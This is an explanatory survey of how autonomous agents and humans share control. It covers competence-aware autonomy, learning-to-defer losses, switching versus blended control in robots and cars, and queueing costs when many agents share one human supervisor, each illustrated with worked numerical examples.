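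The extended version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), uses a simulated car in which the driver taking full control has a cost of 10 and supervising has a cost of 1. An override adds 10, because the driver then has to finish the manoeuvre. If x is the chance of an override, supervised driving has an expected cost of 1 + 10x on top of the cost of the manoeuvre itself, so it has a lower expected cost than a handoff whenever x is below 0.9.

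Suppose the car's initial estimate of x is 50%, with the weight of two observations. The expected cost of supervision is then 6. After ten supervised attempts with one override, the estimate falls to 2/12, or 17%, and the expected cost falls to 2.7.

Unsupervised driving carries none of these costs, so the planner will often choose it. But the agent can't freely raise its own level of autonomy. Under a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, it may try only a level next to one it already uses, and it must ask the person first if that level isn't on the list.

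Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given full knowledge of how the person responds. Competence therefore depends on both the agent and the person. By this definition, a capable car with a nervous owner has low competence, while a poor car may have high competence if its owner is careless and the car's own model omits the danger.

Under certain conditions, the system will provably end up using the right level of autonomy in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person. The system must keep meeting every situation and trying every action there. The person's responses must be mostly consistent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. The person must also be willing to permit each level on the way from the starting level to the best one.

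The theorem guarantees that the agent will come to match its supervisor's standards, whether they are good or bad. An agent that learned from the lenient reviewers in Yan's experiment would often be encouraged to overreach.

### How much feedback it took

In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross a campus with busy crosswalks and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from people's responses. On its first delivery, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions and did 42% alone. After 150 deliveries on the same route and about 275 signals from the person, it did 87.5% alone and handed over the rest. When the route changed every time, the robot needed about 375 signals and 450 deliveries to use the right level of autonomy almost everywhere.

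A simulated car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It reached the right level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 feedback signals. By then it was passing the obstacle without supervision, so it received no more feedback and never learned about the situations it had rarely or never met.

These are modest demands, and the signals came from help the robot needed anyway. But the people were simulated, and the number of signals needed depends on how consistently a person responds. In the 2022 driving tests, a simulated person who gave the expected response 80% of the time had to give about twice as many signals as one who gave it 90% of the time.

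Real drivers may be harder to learn from. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car. One feature of the driving situation was associated with slightly fewer overrides of one type by the first driver and slightly more by the second. The strongest correlation between any feature and any type of override was about 0.55 in magnitude, and most were far weaker. A car that learned from one driver would therefore predict the other's overrides badly, and would often be wrong about the first driver's too.

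### When the person's responses look random

Poor predictions may mean that the person is reacting to something the agent's model leaves out. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and whose model doesn't distinguish the two. If it asks to open ten doors of each kind, and the person approves every push door and refuses every pull door, the robot records 50% approval for "doors". More requests won't improve its predictions, because the estimate is already correct for the category it uses.

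The 2022 version looks for the missing distinction.

1. It finds situations where it has plenty of feedback but can't predict any response with high confidence.
2. It picks one and searches the features that its sensors record but its planner ignores, such as the weather or whether a car is waiting behind.
3. It adds each promising feature, or group of features, to the feedback model and trains the model on part of the data.
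4. It tests the models on the rest of the data and keeps the best feature if it improves the predictions enough.

For the doors, the feature "push or pull" would split the 50% into 100% for push doors and 0% for pull doors, so the robot could open the push doors without asking.

In the obstacle-passing simulation, the system with this procedure reached the right level in all or nearly all the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 signals. Without it, the system sometimes gave the human full control across much of the road, even where the car could have driven itself. The procedure can't find a feature that no sensor records. It also learns the person's reasons for taking over, even when they don't concern safety. One simulated driver took over because other cars were waiting behind, so the car learned to hand over in those situations even though it could drive without help.

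### Training a predictor and a handoff rule together

In learning to defer, a program trains on records of past cases that include both the human's decision and the right answer. It learns to make predictions and to choose which cases to leave to the human. The idea goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which compared it with rejection learning, where a program declines cases regardless of who will decide them. At each deferral rate, the program that had adapted to the human was more accurate.

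Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss in its simplest form as the average over all cases of

[predictor wrong] × [case kept] + [human wrong] × [case deferred].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't, so the loss is the combined error rate of the predictor and the human. The loss is lowest if the program defers whenever the human is more likely to be right than the predictor's best guess. A designer can increase the second term by a penalty for asking the human, or replace the 1s with penalties that reflect the actual harm of each error.

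The predictor that is best overall may work poorly with a human. Suppose 60 of every 100 invoices are domestic and 40 are foreign. The manager judges 95% of the domestic ones correctly but only half of the foreign ones. The company can choose between two simple predictors.

| | Domestic invoices right | Foreign invoices right | Total right alone | Total right with the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
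| Predictor A | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 78 | 81 |
| Predictor B | 36 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 70 | 91 |

With either predictor, the manager should take the domestic invoices and get 57 right. Predictor A's skill with domestic invoices is then almost useless, while B is good at the kind the manager handles poorly. A company that first trained the most accurate predictor and then worked out when to defer would choose A and make 19 errors per hundred instead of the 9 it would make with B.

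The example assumes that the predictor cannot do well on both kinds of invoice. If a predictor could give the best possible answer on every invoice, it would also be the best one to pair with a human. Joint training should therefore help most when the model is small or data are scarce.

The loss is hard to minimize directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label the program can choose, and minimize

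−log P(correct label) − [human right] × log P(defer).

Suppose the program's best label is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of case and the human is right 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the program gives its best label a probability of 0.8/1.9, or 42%, and "defer" a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the program correctly defers. The paper proves that this works in general, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

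Their experiments support the claim that joint training helps more when data is scarce. They paired an image classifier with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of ten categories and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, joint training got 70% right, compared with 62% when separate models estimated the classifier's and the expert's reliability. With the full 50,000 images, the advantage averaged about one percentage point across experts of varying skill. In detecting hate speech, the two methods were about equally accurate.

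Recent work drops the assumption that one human with fixed abilities is always available. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions that handle several experts, missing human labels and conditions that change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a pool of experts that changes while the program is learning.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the deferral rule depend on the expert's recent performance. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their program learns the pattern of such a decline from data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' fatigue model assumed a particular curve.

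Mou and colleagues tested the method on images with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most, the method raised the combined accuracy of the human and the program from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session people usually get worse. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time.

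### When one handoff affects the next

Learning to defer treats each case separately, but a driver who takes over also determines which lane the car will be in when it gets control back. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, therefore choose who acts at every step of an MDP, with

cost of a step = cost of what happens on the road + cost of that party's control + cost of switching.

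The last term is zero if the same party stays in control. Suppose a human avoids a loss of 2 per step in heavy traffic, human control carries a penalty of 1 per step, and each switch carries a penalty of 3. Handing over for n heavy steps and then switching back gains n − 6, so it is worthwhile only if n is greater than 6. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare a gain of 1 with a penalty of 3 and never switch.

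The best choice also depends on who is already driving. Suppose the human is driving when traffic clears, and the agent would drive equally well on the empty road. The human should keep control if the road will be clear for fewer than six steps, because returning control to the agent would reduce the penalty by 1 per step, but switching to the agent and back would add 6.

The algorithm starts without knowing how either party drives or how road conditions change. It plans as if the unknown probabilities were as favourable as the data allow, so it tries unfamiliar options and learns from the results. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the average amount per step by which it does worse than the best policy shrinks towards zero. In their simulation, a machine trained on empty roads shared a three-lane road with a simulated human who misjudged obstacles slightly. The algorithm learned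 to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the human in heavy traffic.

These models assume that a recent change of control doesn't affect how anyone drives. A fixed switching cost doesn't capture the danger of the first few seconds after a real driver takes over.

### Learning to ask by imitating an expert

An agent can also learn to drive by copying an expert. Its small mistakes soon take it into situations that the expert never demonstrated, so the expert needs to step in during training. *BlenDAgger* (2026) distinguishes human-gated methods, in which a person watches and intervenes, from robot-gated ones, in which the robot asks for help. Watching takes constant attention, and robots usually ask when they are uncertain, which may not be when they need help.

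Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained an agent to predict when an expert would intervene. The expert watches the first two drives and corrects mistakes. From these, the agent learns a score that is near −1 for the expert's actions and near +1 for the agent's actions that differ substantially from them. Training also passes the score back to earlier steps, so it can rise before a problem occurs. The agent asks for help when the score is unusually high and takes back control when its actions are close to the expert's again.

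Cai and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, allowing each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. They trained each agent five times and, after each training run, tested it without help on 50 drives on new roads. The new method completed 82% of drives, close to the expert's 84%. Two methods in which the agent asked the expert when uncertain completed 58% and 60%, and two in which the expert watched throughout completed 61% and 62%. Without the step that spreads the score backwards, the new method completed 57%.

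The "expert" was another trained program, so unlike a human, it never got tired or distracted. Also, the score measures disagreement with the expert rather than error, so an agent that had found a better way round an obstacle would still ask for help there.

### What a handoff hides

To learn when to hand over, the agent needs to compare its own choice with the human's on the same decision, but the data lack part of that comparison. Nobody sees how the agent's choice would have turned out when the human decides, or what the human would have done when the agent decides.

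Suppose an agent keeps 900 easy invoices and gets 97% right, and hands 100 difficult ones to a manager, who gets 75% right. If the agent would have got only 60% of the difficult ones right, the handoffs prevented 15 mistakes, even though the manager's accuracy was lower than the agent's. The agent can check this by recording its own answer before each handoff, provided that someone later finds out which invoices were genuine.

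If the driver of an autonomous car brakes, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. A competence-aware system counts every override as evidence against the car, even a needless one. If the driver is nervous, the car may keep handing over manoeuvres it could have managed.

A model can sometimes fill in the missing human decisions. Mozannar and Sontag had annotators' answers for only 5,000 of their 55,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict where an annotator would go wrong on the rest. The resulting system got 96.3% right, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models. But such predictions go out of date when the human changes. Mou and colleagues point out that a program that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't detect when the expert recovers, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check. If a manager is right 90% of the time, an agent could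 estimate that accuracy to within about 6 percentage points from 100 randomly chosen cases, but it would have to interrupt the manager for each one.

Basich (2020) notes in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* that when an agent is itself modified, what it learned earlier may no longer apply, but discarding all of it would waste the feedback people gave. One option is to lower the agent's level of autonomy only in the affected situations and let it regain the higher level as it proves competent.

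Finding out whether the agent can act alone may be dangerous. The switching algorithm's guarantee concerns average cost over a long period, so it doesn't rule out early crashes. Supervised driving is a safer way to collect evidence, but it takes a long time to rule out rare failures. A car that fails once in 20 attempts on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 60 without a failure. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the supervisor would have to watch about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

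## Should control switch between human and agent, or be blended?

In the models so far, either the human or the agent acts at each step. When both can steer, the system can also combine their commands. A person might push a joystick to move a robot arm towards a cup while the agent adjusts the arm's path, or a driver might turn the wheel while a motor also pushes on it. Arbitration is the rule that combines the two commands or chooses between them.

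Switching and blending control are both old ideas. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to NASA work on space robots in the early 1970s. Researchers later grouped it with "traded control", in which human and machine take turns. Of the 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 used a blend of human and machine inputs and 12 used traded control.

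### How linear blending works

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe many kinds of assistance with one formula:

command = (1 − α) × U + α × P.

U is the human's command, P is the command the agent would give by itself, and α is the agent's weight, between 0 and 1. If the human pushes the arm left at 10 cm a second and the agent would move it forward at the same speed, then α = 0.5 moves it diagonally, at 5 cm a second in each direction. A handoff is the special case in which α jumps straight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

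To choose P, the agent has to work out what the person is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's aims from their actions. It assumes that people usually take efficient routes, so the probability of a movement falls exponentially with the effort it wastes. Suppose a cup and a box are equally likely goals before the person moves. The movement so far has wasted 0.5 units of effort if the person wants the cup, and 2 if they want the box. The goals then have weights of e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and e^(−2) = 0.135, so the probability of the cup is 0.607 / 0.742, or about 82%.

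The agent's weight then rises with its confidence. In a small experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, measured confidence by distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.5 at 20 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. This is a crude measure, since a hand may pass close to a glass on its way to the bottle behind it.

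They compared two arbitration rules. A timid rule raised α with the agent's confidence, up to a limit, and never took control away from the person. An aggressive rule gave the agent full control once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students guided a robot with their own arm movements to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the agent headed for whichever object was nearer to the user's current position, so it started toward the wrong one.

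Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and 30 seconds longer when the agent had the wrong goal than when it had the right one. The aggressive rule was 19 seconds slower overall because its mistakes were hard to correct. But on difficult tasks where the agent had the right goal, every user was faster with the aggressive rule and preferred it. On easy tasks where the agent had the right goal, users were split, and some preferred the timid rule even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

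### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The user steers to pass 60 cm to the left of the pillar's centre, and the agent steers to pass 60 cm to the right. The chair needs 50 cm to clear it, so either plan is safe. Blending the two inputs with equal weight (α = 0.5) steers the chair straight into the pillar.

Changing the weight α a little doesn't help. The chair's distance to the right of the pillar's centre is 120α − 60, so it hits the pillar at any α between about 8% and 92%. The chair misses the pillar only if one party has nearly all the control, which is almost the same as switching.

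*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proves that linear blending is not, in general, the best way to balance safety, efficiency and agreement between the human and the agent, because it represents each of them by a single plan. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend of two safe commands will cause a collision.

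An agent that keeps several plans for each party can avoid this. Suppose the agent calculates that passing on the right is best, but passing on the left would take only a second longer. When the user steers the wheelchair left, the agent should drop its first plan and help the user pass on the left. A linear blend can't do this because its formula doesn't include the left-hand plan.

### Planning for several possible goals

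An agent that predicts one goal and then blends gives little help while it is unsure, even if some movement would be useful for every likely goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, therefore treat assistance as a POMDP. The agent knows the robot arm's position but not the user's goal, which it infers from the user's joystick inputs alone. If it also used the arm's path as evidence, it would move the arm towards a cup, observe the arm approaching the cup, and become more confident that the user wanted the cup.

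The agent chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over the possible goals. Suppose the cup is ahead on the left and the box ahead on the right. The table gives the total time to finish the task, in seconds, after each first movement.

| First movement | If the goal is the cup | If the goal is the box | Average, cup 50% likely | Average, cup 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 14 | 11.5 | 9.25 |
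| Forward | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Right | 14 | 9 | 11.5 | 13.75 |

With even odds, the agent should move forward, which brings the arm closer to both objects. It should turn left only when the cup is more than 90% likely to be the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues' version also penalizes the agent for departing from the user's command, by adding the squared difference between the command and the agent's action to the cost.

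Solving this POMDP exactly would take far too long, so the paper uses an approximation called hindsight optimization. It assumes the agent will know the goal for certain from the next step onwards. The agent can then work out the best plan for each goal separately and average the costs, as in the table.

This assumption makes gathering information look useless. Suppose the agent could take one second to ask "cup or box?", and that asking and then finishing would take 10 seconds in total for either goal. Moving forward looks better, at an estimated 9.5 seconds, but that estimate is correct only if the goal becomes clear immediately afterwards. If the user gives no more input, the agent has to guess. If a correct guess takes 9.5 seconds in total and a wrong one takes 14.5, the average is 12, and the agent should have asked. The approximation never favours a question that only reveals the goal,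 because it assumes the agent is about to learn the goal anyway.

Javdani and colleagues accept this assumption because a joystick user supplies evidence constantly and would probably find questions frustrating. It is less reasonable for a user who can send only a few signals a minute.

Ten people with experience in robotics tested the method by using two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the POMDP method than with blending, and moved the joysticks less. But they tended to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the POMDP method), the average was 2.9, though with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. The users knew they were faster with the POMDP method but felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

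Users who preferred the POMDP method let the agent control most of the movement and only nudged the arm towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the agent. The model assumes that people ignore the assistance when they choose their commands, so the agent may mistake this resistance for evidence about the goal. Also, if people value control for its own sake, a method that mostly minimizes time has the wrong objective. A larger penalty for departing from the user's command would help, but the right size seems to differ from person to person.

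### Blending with learned policies

Many newer robot arms use vision-language-action models, which learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a person correct such a model with a game controller and compared three arbitration rules. In all three, the agent has full control when the person gives no input.

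- Takeover: the person has full control while giving input.
- Equal blend: each party has a weight of one half.
- Agreement-based blend: the agent's weight is α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Under the agreement-based rule, the agent's command gets almost all the weight if it points the same way as the human's, and almost none if it points the opposite way. The two commands get equal weight if they are at a right angle.

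In a simulation, fourteen people put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Users rated their own workload from 0 to 100, and the times include only successful attempts.

| Control | Success in simulation | Success with real arm | Time with real arm | Workload with real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 44.8 s | – |
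| Human alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 36.2 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 41.2 |

With the real arm, the human and agent together did much better than either alone, and the person gave input less than half the time. Of the three rules, takeover had the highest success rate and received 6 of the 13 first-place votes, but it was the slowest. The main tests compared each rule with the human alone, so they don't establish which rule is best.

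The equal blend was no better than the human alone in simulation. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because one task required a long movement opposite to the agent's, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. The agreement-based rule solves that problem, but it can still steer the arm into the pillar. If the person steers 45 degrees to the left and the agent 45 degrees to the right, the commands are at a right angle, so the weights are equal and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and note that users can escape by pushing directly against the agent's movement.

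They also tested the system at the home of a man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced at controlling robots and worked the joysticks with his shoulders. With the real arm, the three rules reduced his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate. He still ranked full manual control first and reported a lower workload with it.

Some other methods influence what the model generates instead of averaging its output with a human command. A model trained on demonstrations of passing an obstacle on the left and on the right can generate either movement. Hagenow and colleagues describe inference-time policy steering, in which a person marks a point, sketches a path or nudges the arm, which makes the model more likely to generate matching movements. In principle, this should avoid the pillar problem, because the person's input selects a side.

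In Zhou and colleagues' test of 34 simulated kitchen tasks, however, the agreement-based blend succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 66% for the steering technique and 45% for the model alone. An expert user corrected the arm as it moved in the blended version, while the steering technique worked from a target position. The blend's higher success rate may therefore be due more to continuous correction by a skilled person than to averaging.

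### Comparing the two forms

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared switching with a form of sharing that doesn't average commands. Users wearing virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot through a forest polluted with toxic waste. In the switching version, they could take over the steering at any time. In the shared version, they used the joystick to tell the robot's planner how far left or right they wanted to go, up to 5 metres, and the planner found a path that also avoided the obstacles it knew about.

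| | Switching | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Time, first study | 287 s | 283 s |
| Time, second study, while also spotting animals | 335 s | 324 s |
| Users who preferred it, first study | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Users who preferred it, second study | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The two versions also had similar workloads and similar ratings of perceived control. None of these differences was significant, and the statistical analysis mostly favoured no real difference. People who liked switching said it was simple and gave them more control, while those who liked sharing said it took less effort.

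Delay affects the two forms differently. The robot in this study normally moved at 1 metre a second, and commands took a second to reach it, so it travelled a metre before responding. Some users found it easier to change the path than to steer with this delay. The same delay would affect a linear blend, since the human's half of each command would be a second out of date. If the human is in the vehicle, though, blending avoids a wait of several seconds for them to take over, because they are already steering. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 driving experiment in which people had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time when the car helped to turn the wheel, and 21.2% when they steered alone.

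However, blending needs the human's attention throughout. Suppose each minute of attention carries a penalty of 1, and each handoff requires five minutes of steering and carries an extra penalty of 3 for the interruption. An hour of blending then carries a penalty of 60, and each handoff a penalty of 8. If both lead to equally good driving, handoffs are better when the agent needs help up to seven times an hour, and blending is better when it needs help more often. People may also lose focus when their input rarely seems to matter, in which case blending still carries the penalty but loses the benefit of human judgment.

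Switching makes it clear who should be steering, as long as both parties know whose turn it is. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists six pitfalls of automation, including losing track of the situation or of the automation's mode. Blending avoids some of this confusion because the driver is always involved. If the car assists by pushing on the steering wheel, as in the simulator used for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the driver can also feel what the agent is trying to do and resist it. But after an accident, it may be hard to say who was responsible for a movement that neither party commanded.

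Blending reveals what the human and the agent would each have done at the same moment, which a handoff hides. This helps the agent learn where it disagrees with the human, although it still can't see how either command would have turned out alone.

Loss of skill is another of the six pitfalls. Drivers who always get help may forget how to manage without it, though they still get more practice than drivers who hand over completely. Designers can also reduce the help over time. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that teaches people to drive racing cars and gives less steering assistance as their performance improves. There is little evidence about long-term effects. Hagenow and colleagues found that most experiments lasted less than an hour. In the studies with more than two participants, the median number was ten.

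Some decisions can't be averaged. Paying half of a fraudulent invoice still loses half the money, and paying half of a genuine one leaves the supplier waiting for the rest. Even a robot arm has this problem, because its gripper must be either open or closed. Zhou and colleagues blended the arm's movements but not the gripper's. After the user opened or closed the real gripper, the agent couldn't reverse the action for five seconds.

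An agent can still combine beliefs before it makes a single choice. If it is 95% sure that an invoice is genuine and the manager is 60% sure, the average is 77.5%, which is below the 83% needed to pay, so the agent should leave the invoice unpaid. A simple average is crude, and it works better for the agent to update on the manager's view, as it does when it asks for advice. This is the closest equivalent to blending for yes-or-no decisions. The two can also split a decision, with the manager deciding whether to pay and the agent choosing the date.

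### Blending normally and switching in an emergency

A hybrid system can blend the two commands when they are compatible and switch when they aren't. In the wheelchair example, the agent could simulate the blended path before following it. If that path hits the pillar but the user's own path is safe, the agent should set its own weight to zero. If only the agent's path is safe, the agent should take over until the danger has passed.

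*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes similar earlier systems. Some take control briefly to stop the robot from entering an unsafe state. Another changes the human's command only when that command would make a collision inevitable. Hagenow and colleagues cite a system that instead gives the human more authority as the robot's visual measurements get worse.

The agent can use the threshold from the invoice example to decide when to take over. If a needless takeover loses 5 and a justified one avoids a loss of 100, the agent should take over when the chance of a collision it could prevent is above 5/105, or about 5%. This works only if the agent has considered the right possibilities. A driver who swerves towards a hedge may be avoiding a child the car hasn't detected, and taking over would then be disastrous.

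Returning full control to the human can also be dangerous when the human and the agent have been steering together. If the car has been supplying 30% of the steering force in a turn and suddenly stops, a driver who keeps applying the same force will supply only 70% of what the turn needs. The car should therefore warn the driver before reducing its share, and reduce it gradually if there is time.

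## What if many agents share one human?

In most of the models so far, each agent has its own human. In practice, one developer may run several coding agents at once, and one operator may look after dozens of cars. According to Waymo's *Advice Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (2026), about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time to assist the company's 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43 cars. When agents share a human, each request makes the others wait longer, so whether an agent should ask depends partly on what the other agents need.

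### How one question delays the others

Suppose a manager takes two minutes on average to answer a question, and so can answer 30 an hour. Each agent asks three questions an hour. If questions arrive at random, answering times vary randomly too, and the manager takes questions in order, the standard queueing formula for the average time from question to answer with n agents is

1 / (30 − 3n) hours.

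One more question also delays the questions that arrive after it.

| Agents | Average time to get an answer | Waiting that one more question adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 10 | No limit | No limit |

In the invoice example, a decision by a manager who was right 90% of the time was worth 3.6 more than the agent's own. Suppose eight agents share that manager and each minute of delay costs 0.1. An agent expects to wait ten minutes, at a cost of 1, so asking gains 2.6 before counting delays to the other agents. But the question also adds a total of 40 minutes to the other agents' waits, at a cost of 4. Asking would therefore lose the company 1.4 overall, so the agent should decide alone.

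With ten agents, questions arrive as fast as the manager can answer them, and the queue keeps growing. Real agents may stop asking while they wait, which limits the queue but leaves them idle. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore has designers choose the rule for referring actions to humans together with the number of staff. Even a queue that doesn't grow is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time left to undo the action. If nobody can respond within that time, the framework requires the agent to treat the action as refused.

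### Searching before asking

Agents can also shorten the queue by finding answers themselves. In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent handles a purchase for the same manager and lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The fact may be recorded in an earlier order, or only the manager may know it.

In each period, an agent can either search the records for the missing fact or do other work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the manager and carry on with either. In each period, the manager is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. An agent that finds the fact before getting an answer withdraws its question. The model has four costs.

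| Cost | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Delay | Every period in which a task is unfinished, with a higher cost for more urgent tasks |
| Search | Every search |
| Notification | Every question an agent submits |
| Answering | Every question the manager answers |

Let p be the probability that the fact is on record, and s the probability that a search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

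p × s × (1 − s)^k / [1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k].

If p is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the first search, 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21 after one failure, and 0.075 / 0.55 = 0.14 after two. Each failure makes it less likely that the fact is on record, just as each minute of silence made it less likely that a user was present.

An agent with no other work needs two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching if it has already asked and the manager is unavailable. In that position, another search is worthwhile if

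chance of success × (answering cost + delay cost of the expected wait) > search cost.

Suppose the manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. If answering and each period of delay both cost 1, a successful search saves 3. If each search costs 0.1, searching is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance is 4.3% after four failed searches and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure.

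A search that succeeds before the agent asks also avoids the notification cost, so the number of failed searches the agent should accept before asking depends on that cost. It should ask at once if the cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At 60, the sixth search is worthwhile only if the agent hasn't already asked.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

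Wang and colleagues show that having other work can leave an agent with less time to search before it bothers anyone. Suppose there is an even chance that the fact is on record, and one search settles whether it is. The manager is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, while notification, answering and one period of delay each cost 1. The expected total costs are as follows.

| | Search first, ask if it fails | Ask first, search if the manager is unavailable |
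|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching, because it would otherwise sit idle. An agent with other work has to delay that work to search, but can continue it while the manager answers. It should therefore ask first, and the chance that the manager has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%.

This depends on the agent being able to search after asking and withdraw the question. Without that option, asking first would cost 4.0, and the busy agent should search first. Letting agents withdraw questions lowers the total cost here but gives the manager more questions to answer. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would rate this as worse performance.

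Both effects also appear when agents can search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the single-agent settings Wang and colleagues tried, the best policy required more answers from the human when there was one more period of other work.

### Why no fixed ranking is always best

When several questions are waiting, the manager has to choose which to answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each question using only its own task and picks the highest score is always optimal.

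In their example, the manager is always available and one search shows whether a fact is on record. I will describe the tasks as orders for laptops, desks and signs.

| Order | Delay cost per period | Chance the fact is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 4 | 75% |
| Desks | 1 | 10% |
| Signs | 0.5 | 0 |

With only the laptop and desk questions to answer, the manager should answer the laptop question first. The desks then have a 90% chance of waiting another period, for an expected cost of 0.9. If the manager answered the desk question first, the laptops would have a 25% chance of waiting, for an expected cost of 1.0.

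The signs reverse this order, because only the manager can supply their missing fact. If the laptops go first, there is a 90% chance that the manager spends the next period on the desks while the signs wait, so the signs' extra wait has an average cost of 0.45. If the desks go first, the chance that the signs have to wait for the laptops is only 25%, and the average cost falls to 0.125. That difference is enough to put the desks first.

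Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of two chosen tasks clearly should go before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of these sets and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A good ranking may therefore do nearly as well as the best policy, even though it can't be perfect.

### Putting a price on shared attention

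Planning for all the tasks together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. The price of shared attention for a pair is

cost when the two share a human − cost of each with a human of its own.

Suppose the manager is available half the time, and the laptop and desk agents can do nothing more without an answer. The manager should answer the laptop question first, which makes the desk agent wait two extra periods on average. Each extra period loses 1, so the expected loss from the delay is 2.

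The policy estimates a group's future cost by adding up the cost of each task alone and the cost for every pair of tasks. In each period, it compares plans for which agents search, work or ask and which question the manager answers, then picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

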